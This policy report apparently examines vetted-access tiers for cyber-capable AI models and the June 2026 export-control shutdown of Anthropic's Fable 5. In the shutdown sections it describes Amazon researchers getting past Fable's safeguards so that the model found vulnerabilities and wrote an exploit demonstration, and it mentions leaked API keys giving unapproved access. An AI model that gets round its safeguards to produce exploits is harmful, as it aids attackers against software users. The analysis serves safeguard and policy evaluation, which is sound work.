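OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* explains that, after approval, an administrator must still enable Daybreak for particular staff or for a software project that serves no outside customers. Changes to a project's settings take up to about 15 minutes. Daybreak does not itself require customers to give up zero data retention, which they must arrange separately. A project under zero retention that uses GPT-6 Cyber through the API generally also needs a safety arrangement called Private Safety Processing.

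Under the terms on its application page, OpenAI may suspend or end a customer's access at its sole discretion, without a refund, or demand more documents before letting the customer continue. Customers may not share or sell access without written consent, and they must cover OpenAI's costs if someone sues over a use that broke the terms.

OpenAI has already changed the conditions for people it had approved. It gave individual users until 1 October 2026 to register a physical security key or lose Daybreak access.

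Losing Blue access is milder than the cut-offs that Windsurf and others faced in 2025, because OpenAI can restore the ordinary safeguards and leave the customer with the same models. A customer who loses Red access also loses the specialised cyber models, and work that depended on them may stop. OpenAI cannot recover exploits that either customer has already saved.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

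Anthropic began with a much smaller group. Fortune (2026) reported that the public first learned of Anthropic's Mythos model in March 2026, when the company accidentally published a draft announcement. On 7 April the company announced Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing, a programme that offered the model to 11 named partners and to more than 40 other organisations that built or maintained critical software. The partners included Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation.

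Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been present for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. Anthropic had no plans to release the model publicly because the company did not yet have safeguards that could reliably block the most dangerous answers. It promised participants up to $100 million in free use.

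IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls this arrangement differential access, because a few organisations got abilities that others did not. The institute urged governments to treat the model as a national security risk. It noted that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, was already notably better at hacking than earlier models.

In June, Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic said that, as far as it knew, no AI developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release. It considered filters that were both strong and precise hard to build, because a defender and an attacker may want the same help.

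### One model under two names

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It was the same model as the restricted Mythos 5, but with different safeguards. When a user asked Fable 5 for something risky in cybersecurity or biology, the system sent the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Anthropic expected this to happen in fewer than 5% of sessions.

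The filters were strong enough for a general release partly because they blocked a wide range of security work, including much that was harmless. Later versions blocked less. Anthropic allowed Fable 5.1 to find vulnerabilities, though still not to write exploits for them, and said its newest filters wrongly blocked 60% fewer cybersecurity requests. Anthropic was releasing features in stages, and could reverse this by tightening the filters again.

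The same arrangement makes it easier to remove someone from the vetted tier. A security firm that loses Mythos can continue most of its ordinary work on Fable, losing only the tasks that Fable's safeguards block. Its staff probably know Fable's prices, interface and writing style already. But a fault in the underlying model would affect both versions, and in June Anthropic had to take both offline for a time.

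Results published with the November versions suggest that restricting access to Mythos models matters less than the safeguards on generally available ones. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7% on CyScenarioBench, a test of hacking skill, while Claude Opus 5.5, a model on general sale, scored 67.6% with its safeguards off. By autumn, anyone who could defeat Opus's safeguards might therefore have obtained abilities that Anthropic had reserved for a few dozen organisations in April.

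### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

On 6 October, Anthropic replaced its single level of reduced safeguards for security professionals with three tiers. Existing Glasswing members moved to the highest tier. All three include the Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, but they differ in which kinds of security work the filters allow.

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it allows | Limit on users |
|---|---|---|---|
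| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Investigating attacks, analysing malware and confirming vulnerabilities | None by default |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests and writing exploits | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Organisations that test critical systems | Break-in tests of systems such as power grids and payment networks | 25 |

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists the evidence applicants must provide. An individual shows a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its registration number and describes its security work. A testing firm applying for Red Team Access can prove its standing with a professional accreditation or public credit for discovering a vulnerability. A smaller firm without such proof must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and show evidence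 of recent work. Staff at the two higher tiers need background checks.

Anthropic aims to decide on Defense applications in two days and Red Team applications in two weeks, although high demand has delayed Red Team decisions. It sets no target for Specialized Access applications, which it reviews with the US government. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

Some organisations may fail vetting however good their paperwork is. An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says the company considers whether a government could compel an applicant to hand over its access. The company is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or police.

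Approved users must normally let Anthropic keep their data so that it can look for misuse. The default for Mythos models is 30 days. Organisations that already had an exemption for Fable or Mythos can keep it for internal work. The rule can conflict with privacy promises made by other software companies. Cursor's *Cyber Safeguards* warns that the coding tool's Privacy Mode does not apply to requests sent to a Claude model with reduced cyber safeguards. Anthropic is preparing an alternative in which the data stays in the customer's cloud storage while automated systems check it.

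Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Some limits apply automatically. For example, if a Red Team customer that uses the API adds a 76th person, all of that company's teams lose their special access until it removes someone.

Vetting does not stop outsiders who get in another way. In April 2026, the month Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, people it had not approved gained access to the model. One possible route is a leaked key, such as the one contractors had obtained for several models, including Mythos Preview. An API key works like a password that software sends with each request, so anyone who copies it can pose as the customer. Keys for Defense Access now expire within seven days, which limits how long a thief can use them, and from 15 December 2026 the tier will no longer accept API keys at all.

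### Biology

Approval for security work does not relax the limits on biology. Anthropic runs a separate Life Sciences Verification Program, which it developed with the US government. In September the program was open only by invitation, according to IntuitionLabs (2026), but by November researchers could apply for access to the advanced biology abilities of Mythos 5.2.

Scientists outside the programme may get answers from two different models during one project, because Fable 5.1 passed some biology requests to the weaker Opus 5. IntuitionLabs advises them to record which model answered each request and to repeat important analyses. Otherwise they might mistake a change of model for a scientific result.

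OpenAI, whose models include GPT-Rosalind for biology, also checks life scientists before relaxing its safeguards. It asks applicants to prove their identity, workplace and authority to apply. Their research must fit their institution's purpose, so a dental clinic would have difficulty justifying research on virus design. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers selected institutions a less restricted service and considers their laboratory safety and security controls. In the program's description, OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can make legitimate research much harder.

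The case for restricting access is different in biology. A software company can sometimes fix a vulnerability within days, so a short head start for defenders is useful. Nobody can make people immune to a new virus that quickly, so a head start helps less, and the value of biology tiers depends more on keeping dangerous knowledge from the wrong people indefinitely.

### Giving customers the patch and keeping the model

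In August, Anthropic began offering Mythos 5's abilities to customers who could not use the model directly. Customers of its product Claude Security choose company code for Mythos 5 to scan, and the product returns a list of vulnerabilities, each with a severity rating and a suggested patch. A person must approve every patch, and customers have no way to ask for an exploit. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the greatest danger arises when someone can talk to a model and steer it towards harmful uses.

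Security companies can build similar products, or have their own staff operate the model and give customers a finished report. Anthropic accepts applications for both, but not yet for products that let customers prompt the model. OpenAI has a comparable programme whose partners include Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike and Cloudflare. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) states that access to the underlying model "remains with the approved partner".

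Google took this approach from the start. In July it announced Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber for governments and trusted partners, who would have access only through CodeMender, a tool that finds and repairs vulnerabilities. Google hoped this would give defenders a head start (Google DeepMind, 2026). It later announced the Fairwind Program, which offers CodeMender with a newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, to a trusted group of cloud customers, government agencies and security firms (Google, *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*).

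Output-only access should be easier to withdraw than direct use. Customers haven't written prompts for a particular model, so the provider can replace the model without asking them to rewrite anything. Anthropic has already switched Claude Security from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5. If Mythos became too dangerous to offer, Anthropic could move the product back to Opus 4.8, and customers would probably get worse scans instead of none. They would also keep the patches they had already received, as the provider wants.

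The Pentagon's experience with Maven, where users had built their own workflows around Claude, suggests that this works best for narrow products such as lists of suggested patches, which give users much less to customise.

The output can still help attackers, because a vulnerability report is useful to them until somebody fixes the problem, and even a patch shows where the problem was. The security firm's staff may also have direct access to the model, so the provider must still be able to trust them. Cutting off a large firm may also disrupt hundreds of customers who did nothing wrong.

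### How much time restriction bought

Anthropic's main argument for Glasswing was that it gave defenders a head start. How long that lasted depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting vulnerabilities, so models in general might have been expected to match it around November.

Its lead held at first in a direct comparison. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that the UK AI Security Institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview in May. In the tests, a model must break into two simulated networks step by step. The new version got through the first in six out of ten attempts and the second, which no model had completed before, in three out of ten. It also outperformed GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released in April.

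On 22 June, 11 weeks after the Glasswing announcement, OpenAI's improved GPT-5.5-Cyber beat Mythos 5 on a vulnerability benchmark, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*. This is much sooner than Epoch's estimate suggests, but one benchmark does not measure everything Epoch examined. Defenders still had an advantage, because OpenAI was offering its model to only about 30 partners. As long as both companies kept these abilities behind effective checks, criminals gained little from a second model having them.

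An open-weight model of similar ability would matter more. The British estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag implies that one would appear between August and November 2026, although Mythos was unusually far ahead and might take longer to match. Restricting access probably gave defenders at least two months and perhaps more than seven. Some partners had a few more weeks because they were using the model before the announcement.

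Defenders could not use all of that time. Anthropic kept a public ledger of vulnerabilities its AI had found, and in November, Infosecurity Magazine reported on a critical review of it by the security firm VulnCheck. VulnCheck counted 217 vulnerabilities marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the people responsible for the software, so about 4% had a recorded fix.

The figure may be low partly because many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers, who must confirm that each report is genuine, write a patch and check that it breaks nothing else. A ledger may also be slow to record fixes and may miss those that companies make to their private code. The 217 could include the most dangerous problems. Still, the count suggests that finding vulnerabilities was no longer the main obstacle for these projects. CyberScoop cited a joint report in which three security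 organisations said defenders were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term, as attackers used AI to find and exploit vulnerabilities faster than anyone could patch them.

Repairs went faster where someone had the staff or authority to make them. CyberScoop reported that companies patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks using Claude Security, which was then running on the publicly available Opus 4.8. OpenAI has worked with the security firm Trail of Bits to check reports and write patches for 65 open-source projects. OpenAI's *Daybreak* lists 1,885 issues, 661 patches and 458 patches that the projects accepted. The accepted patches amount to about 24% of the issues, a higher rate than in Anthropic's ledger, though the two companies may count issues differently and users aren't protected until they install the patches.

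The evidence therefore supports a weaker claim than Anthropic's. Restricting access kept a dangerous ability from most attackers for some months, and Anthropic's partners fixed important problems during that time. But most of the vulnerabilities in the public ledger still had no recorded fix when the head start was probably ending. Both companies have responded by funding more than the search for vulnerabilities. Anthropic set up a $35 million fund of free AI use for people securing open-source software, and OpenAI promised $1 billion in subsidised Daybreak access over six months. These subsidies may help, but overworked volunteers still have to review the patches.

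### Who gets to defend

Axios called Anthropic and OpenAI "kingmakers" because they now help decide which security firms have the best tools. Security firms used to compete mainly through their staff, data and equipment. Now a firm with a stronger model may find problems that an equally skilled rival misses. Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were early Glasswing partners and also joined OpenAI's partner programme. Start-ups competing with them had less influence and fewer customers to offer an AI company.

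Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* says the models businesses can buy off the shelf are deliberately a step behind what the AI companies have. Businesses outside the chosen group could therefore face a lasting disadvantage. Google's choice of who could use its cyber model was especially hard to challenge because it published no selection criteria at launch, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026).

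The companies reply that they started small for safety and have kept widening access. In June, OpenAI wrote that such capabilities "should not be concentrated in the hands of a few", and it says Daybreak now includes thousands of security professionals. Anthropic expanded Glasswing from about 50 organisations to 200 in two months and later opened a tier to individuals. A small testing firm can at least learn from Anthropic's published criteria what it must do to qualify. Companies that would never pass the checks for direct access can still get some of the benefit through output-only products.

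These replies address how many get access better than they address who decides. The companies still write the criteria and judge most applications themselves, and OpenAI warns that even a signed commercial contract does not guarantee Daybreak access. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be best placed to run large security projects of this kind. Such a body could also hear appeals from firms that an AI company had rejected or removed.

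Some defenders who are already in a programme also complain that their tier is too weak. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* cites a TechCrunch report that some researchers feel Blue leaves them worse equipped than attackers, who can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. OpenAI's own result from August, in which Blue answered only 2% of advanced requests, gives this complaint some support. Only organisations can currently apply for Red. This excludes independent researchers, whom a defensive programme would want to help because they find many vulnerabilities.

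Withdrawing access can also disrupt a security firm that has come to rely on its tier. If the firm loses access during an investigation, it can apply to a rival provider, but approval may take weeks. In the meantime, it might have to use a less capable open-weight model.

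## June 2026: Fable 5 is switched off worldwide and restored

On Tuesday 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected security partners. On Friday the US government put both models under export controls, and by that night Anthropic had switched them off worldwide for all customers, including the security partners. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model* (Nolan, 2026) describes this as the first time the government had used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

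### From release to shutdown

Anthropic had told the government several times that it was about to release Fable, and officials did not object, according to a source close to the company quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Before the launch, American and British government testers, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

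Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, also tested Fable. They found a way past some of the safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. It also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon told Anthropic, and on Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

Accounts differ on how that conversation came about. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy raised the finding during a call arranged for another purpose, and told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models. A person familiar with Amazon's discussions told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback. Axios reported that at least five other companies called officials about Fable that evening or the next morning.

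Senior officials met on Friday morning to discuss the model. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) describes three calls that followed between officials and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Officials said they spent hours trying to persuade the company to withdraw Fable voluntarily. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and would not explain the threat. Amodei argued that Amazon had found a narrow gap in the safeguards but had not defeated them as a whole.

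The Commerce Department's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. By about 10 p.m. customers had lost both models.

### Why an order about foreigners affected everyone

The order required Anthropic to get government approval before letting anyone abroad, or any foreign national anywhere, use the models. It did not tell the company to shut them down. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties. American export rules treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export, which lawyers call a "deemed export". The order therefore treated a French engineer in California the same as a customer in Paris, and it also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

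A provider can often tell which country a user is connecting from, as OpenAI did when it blocked API traffic from China in 2024, but this does not reveal the user's nationality. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. It therefore switched off both models for everyone.

Keeping only American companies as customers would not have solved the problem. Those companies employ foreigners and sell to them, and their software may send requests to a model on behalf of people the provider knows nothing about. If the hypothetical hospital company had used Fable for its letters, Anthropic would have seen the company's account but not the nationality of the doctor requesting a letter. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned businesses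 that this kind of indirect use might also count as an export.

Mythos 5 was easier to restore in part because Anthropic had vetted its users. On 26 June, the Commerce Department approved its return for what Anthropic called a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, according to Fortune (2026). The group consisted of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The department's letter did not mention Fable, whose public users were not on any list of approved users.

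### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

Officials believed that Amazon had shown how to reach dangerous abilities in a model more capable than its competitors. They asked the National Security Agency to review the findings, and a White House official told Politico they felt they had "proof". Sources also told Semafor that the government suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. In *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, Albergotti (2026) could not establish which group it was or how the White House had learned of the suspected access. Anthropic said that officials had not mentioned Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak and the controls.

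The National Security Agency had pressed for emergency controls before Fable's release, according to a *Washington Post* report cited by Herrera and Nolan. Earlier that spring, Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organisations that would receive Mythos, which officials approved. Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic quickly cut off one telecommunications company when the government asked. The company named in press reports denied any link to China.

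Officials also thought Anthropic was too relaxed. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that the government had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would not have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the fault or paused access.

Anthropic replied that Amazon's technique gave users nothing they could not get elsewhere. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the vulnerabilities in the report. All eight models it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of the single exploit.

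Anthropic also showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security. Moussouris told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask, and that the government's response did not match the findings. But Amazon has not published the report, so other experts cannot check either side's account.

Anthropic's comparison tests marginal risk, as Kapoor and colleagues had recommended for open models in 2024, and is strong evidence that this finding added little danger. It is less useful for judging what else the technique might have unlocked, because Anthropic could test only what Amazon had found. Officials could not know on 12 June whether someone else would get further, and the government may also have had unpublished intelligence. On the public evidence, however, a worldwide shutdown was out of proportion to the jailbreak.

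### Governments and product recalls

Anthropic agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but objected that this order had been made without written evidence or a process set out in law. It argued that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases, because nobody yet knows how to make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks.

Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter to Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. It had more than 40 signatories by the evening of Sunday 14 June, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), and soon had more than 100. The signatories included executives and security specialists from Adobe, Zoom, Google and Nvidia.

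The signatories asked the government to lift the controls and to assess AI risks openly in future. *An Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections* argues that Mythos-class models were good at finding flaws and writing exploits but not uniquely so, and that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind, so taking the best tools away from defenders would do more harm than good. Not all the signatories wanted AI regulation, but they wanted any regulation to use scientific tests and democratic rule-making, to be enforced fairly with time to fix problems, and to restrict no more than public safety required.

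Giving a company time to fix a problem is the hardest of these conditions to apply in an emergency. If attackers are using a jailbreak against a power grid, officials cannot wait several weeks for a hearing. A law could let officials suspend a model immediately for a few days. To extend the suspension, they would have to show the developer their evidence and get an outside review. In June, such a law would have given Anthropic a chance to respond to the government's case in writing, while still letting the government act on the first night.

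Existing law may not have allowed the order. Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI told Fortune that the order was on "very shaky legal ground", because Congress had not designed export controls for public AI services that people use through an API. Courts have also treated published computer code as protected speech. Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under President George W. Bush, welcomed the later decision to lift the restrictions but criticised the government's policy as ad hoc and transactional, according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*.

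A legal expert quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) doubted that AI companies would keep sharing their models voluntarily if the government might act so aggressively on test results they considered wrong. But officials had learned of the problem with Fable 5 from Amazon, and other companies could still report what they found.

### The new filter and the terms of return

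Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday. Two days later, Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal. The government lifted the controls on Tuesday 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Anthropic restored Fable on its own services on Wednesday 1 July. Customers who used it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services had to wait a little longer.

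The main technical change was a new classifier trained to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that the few answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

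Fable's filters already blocked many harmless requests as a deliberate safety margin, so that a small gap in the filters would usually expose only harmless or ambiguous material. Amazon's technique had got past the filters on a task within that margin. Anthropic changed the filters to block the task more reliably, which also caused them to block more ordinary coding and debugging requests.

Suppose programmers send a million harmless debugging requests in a day, and ten other people try the reported technique. A classifier that stops all ten but wrongly flags an extra 0.5% of the harmless requests would interrupt 5,000 of them. Anthropic has not published the actual increase in wrongly flagged requests.

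Requests that the new filter blocked still went to Opus 4.8, which could find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, according to Anthropic's own tests. The filter may therefore have done more to satisfy the government than to keep information about those vulnerabilities from attackers.

Within days of the change, some users complained that Fable refused basic biology questions and restricted more coding tasks, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. A lawyer writing for Steptoe had found before the shutdown that Fable avoided routine questions about pharmaceutical patents, and thought it "even touchier" afterwards. These reports are anecdotal, but they match Anthropic's warning about the filter.

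Anthropic also made several commitments to the government:

- It would give officials early access to models that significantly advanced abilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on those models.
- It would tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks and let them test the repairs.
- It would provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It would help to develop a voluntary security standard for the industry.

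Anthropic had been doing some of this work for nearly two years. Steptoe describes the commitments as conditions of Fable's return, while Anthropic presented them as a mix of existing work and new proposals. Early access alone would probably not have prevented the shutdown, since government testers had examined Fable's safeguards before its launch.

### A scale for judging jailbreaks

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to decide how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has four criteria, and the last column of the table shows how each applies to what is publicly known about Amazon's finding.

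| Criterion | Low score | High score | Amazon's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | Even experts can work much faster | Low, because weaker models did the same |
| Breadth | It helps with one narrow task | It helps with many kinds of attack | Apparently low |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attack takes skill and many attempts | It works on the first or second try | Unclear |
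| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is already widely known online | Possibly high, if the questions were as ordinary as Moussouris said |

The initial proposal does not explain how to combine the scores. A jailbreak that anyone could find but reveals nothing new might get the same average as an obscure one that gives a few experts a powerful weapon, even though the second is far more dangerous. Anthropic also has an interest in giving jailbreaks of its own models low scores, so the scale will be more useful if someone independent can check the scores.

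For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promised to start introducing preliminary protections as soon as it confirmed how serious they were. Its example was a jailbreak that attackers were already using to devastate power grids or banks. Much of the harm could have happened by then. As in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic did not promise to switch off a deployed model, so the protections might be new filters instead.

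Using the scale could still have narrowed the disagreement in June. Amodei and the officials disagreed mainly about capability gain, which outside experts could have tested by giving the same tasks to other models.

### What customers did without Fable

GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant that offers a choice of models, added Fable the day it launched. On 12 June GitHub (2026) suspended it and told users that other Claude models, including Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, still worked. Companies on Copilot's business plans could use Fable only if an administrator switched it on, so many had probably not adopted it before the suspension.

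The change was less smooth at GitLab, which runs a competing service. People who selected Fable in its chat tool got error messages, according to GitLab's *2026-06-13* (2026). Engineers removed the model from the service, which reduced the errors, but users had to choose another model themselves.

This took a few seconds for a person using a chat menu, but companies whose software called Fable through an API had more to do. National Law Review advised them to check model names, automatic routing and backup settings for anything that still pointed to Fable or Mythos. Some systems adopt the newest model automatically, so a company could have been using Fable without deciding to.

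Security teams had a more serious complaint, because many of the companies with access to Mythos were using it to look for vulnerabilities and test their defences. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, told Bloomberg Government that the halt would give defenders less time to prepare before attackers made full use of frontier models. Companies could continue some of their security work with older models, but probably not the tasks for which Anthropic had offered Mythos.

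### Who kept Mythos Preview

The shutdown did not cover every Mythos model. About 200 organisations had Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, and at least some kept it after 12 June. The industrial security company Dragos and the network company Cisco confirmed this to Bloomberg, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*.

Mythos Preview probably stayed available because the order named only Mythos 5 and Fable 5, as heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos* suggests. Some organisations could therefore keep using a model that Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release, while the public lost a newer one with strong safeguards. This was odd, though less so because Anthropic had vetted the Preview users and knew who they were.

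| Model | Who could use it from 12 to 26 June | Who could use it on 1 July |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Nobody outside Anthropic | The public |
| Mythos 5 | Nobody outside Anthropic | More than 100 approved American companies and agencies |
| Mythos Preview | At least some existing users, including Dragos and Cisco | Not publicly confirmed |
| Opus 4.8 | The public | The public |

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had been offered access to Mythos but did not yet have it. According to Agence Europe, it was still negotiating with Anthropic over secure arrangements for using the model. After the order, Anthropic told the agency that it would not get access. Some reports wrongly described ENISA as losing access.

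Anthropic did not explain how it decided who kept access. Dragos and Cisco were American companies already using an older model, while ENISA was a foreign body waiting for what Agence Europe described as Anthropic's latest model. The order would have directly covered ENISA's access to that model. If ENISA had instead asked for Mythos Preview, the order might not have blocked the request, though Anthropic could still have refused while it was negotiating with the government. The Next Web observed that this gave a private company wide discretion over which defenders had the strongest tools.

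Mythos 5 returned to foreign partners more slowly than Fable returned to the public. The interruption lasted less than three weeks for ordinary users but about three months for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which wanted Mythos 5 for defence. ENISA was testing it in September, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. A newer version, Mythos 5.1, existed by then, but Techzine reported that neither ENISA nor the British government's AI institute had received it.

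### Did use recover?

GitHub made Fable available again on 1 July and added its successor, Fable 5.1, in September. The shutdown therefore did not deter GitHub from offering Anthropic's strongest public model.

Spending figures give a rough idea of wider use. Ramp, a company that provides business credit cards, tracks AI purchases by about 70,000 firms. In its July data, quoted by Willison (2026), Fable 5 accounted for 8.0% of spending on Anthropic's models, compared with 28.0% for Opus 4.8 and 8.3% for Sonnet 4.6. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days before the shutdown, so there is no normal month to compare its share with.

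Fable's price probably limited its use more than the interruption did. According to Steptoe, customers paid $10 per million tokens (pieces of words) sent to Fable and $50 per million it produced, about twice the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic had also limited how much subscribers could use Fable and planned to charge separately for it, but on 20 July it permanently included the model in its more expensive subscriptions, at half their usage limits. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, attributed this largely to competition from OpenAI.

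Anthropic's annualised revenue, a month's sales projected over a year, kept growing, from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July. Growth slowed in the third quarter, but *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, gives reasons other than the shutdown, including stronger competition, customers' dislike of some Opus models and the requirement that Fable customers let Anthropic keep their data. The shutdown may have lost Anthropic some sales, but these figures do not show lasting damage.

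### Three days of dependence

Anthropic switched Fable off within five hours of receiving the order and restored it the day after the government lifted the controls. Hosted access made this possible, as Shevlane had said it would, because Anthropic still had the weights and the computers, and customers had no copies.

Most customers could also switch away from Fable easily. Anthropic described it as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, but nobody had used it for more than three days. Few companies could have tested it thoroughly, retrained staff or built important products on it in that time. Most could go back to Opus 4.8, which many had been using the week before. By contrast, the Pentagon took seven months to replace Claude after about two years of use. In the earlier inequality for deciding when withdrawal is worthwhile, the number of Fable customers was very large, but the switching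 cost was low for most of them.

The benefit was probably small as well. People outside the United States could still use Kimi K2.7 and other models that found the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. If a China-linked group had used either model, the shutdown stopped it from asking further questions, but the group kept the answers it had already received.

The same order would have been more disruptive later in the year. In June the government could restrict Anthropic's strongest hacking models and leave the Opus models available. By autumn, Claude Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off scored higher than Mythos 5.1 on a hacking test. A government worried about that level of ability would have had to restrict Opus as well, which might have left customers with only much older models. Some of those will have been retired too, so a provider that wants to be able to withdraw its stronger models has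 a reason to keep a weaker one running even when few people use it.

The case is weaker evidence of what a company would do without an order. Amodei resisted withdrawing Fable three days after its launch, when withdrawing it was as easy as it would ever be. But he did not believe the model was dangerous, so his refusal does not show how Anthropic would respond to a threat it took seriously.

Outside the United States, the shutdown made dependence on American AI companies a political issue. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable when it was switched off. France's Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, a government advisory council, called the shutdown a real example of the "kill switch" Europeans had feared. It thought a large-scale or lasting loss of ordinary services such as office software was unlikely, but urged governments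 and businesses to reduce their dependence.

Anthropic expects that something similar could happen again. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), the company warns investors in its IPO prospectus that such orders could seriously damage its reputation with customers, whatever the outcome.

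## June to December 2026: governments take part in deciding who gets access

On 2 June 2026, ten days before the export-control order that took Fable 5 offline, President Trump signed a gentler executive order inviting developers to show their strongest models to officials before releasing them. Officials were still working out the details when OpenAI was ready to launch GPT-5.6, so they improvised.

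### The order of 2 June

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* applies to "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests and consults other officials to decide which models qualify. The tests measure hacking ability, so the order would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but excellent at designing biological viruses.

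A developer that takes part can ask the government whether a model qualifies. If it does, the developer gives officials access for up to 30 days and works with them to choose the "trusted partners" who receive the model next. Under the order, the 30 days are counted back from the release to partners, though news reports often described them as a wait before public release. If a developer planned to give partners a model on 1 September and everyone else on 1 October, officials could have it from 2 August, two months before the public. The developer could do its own testing in the same weeks, so giving officials early access need not delay the launch.

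A draft from May would have given the government up to 90 days. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that some people in the industry had pushed for 14 days.

The order states that it does not authorise the government to require a licence for new models. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls the order voluntary in form but points out that it creates extensive procedures, including tests by the NSA and a review period that the government manages.

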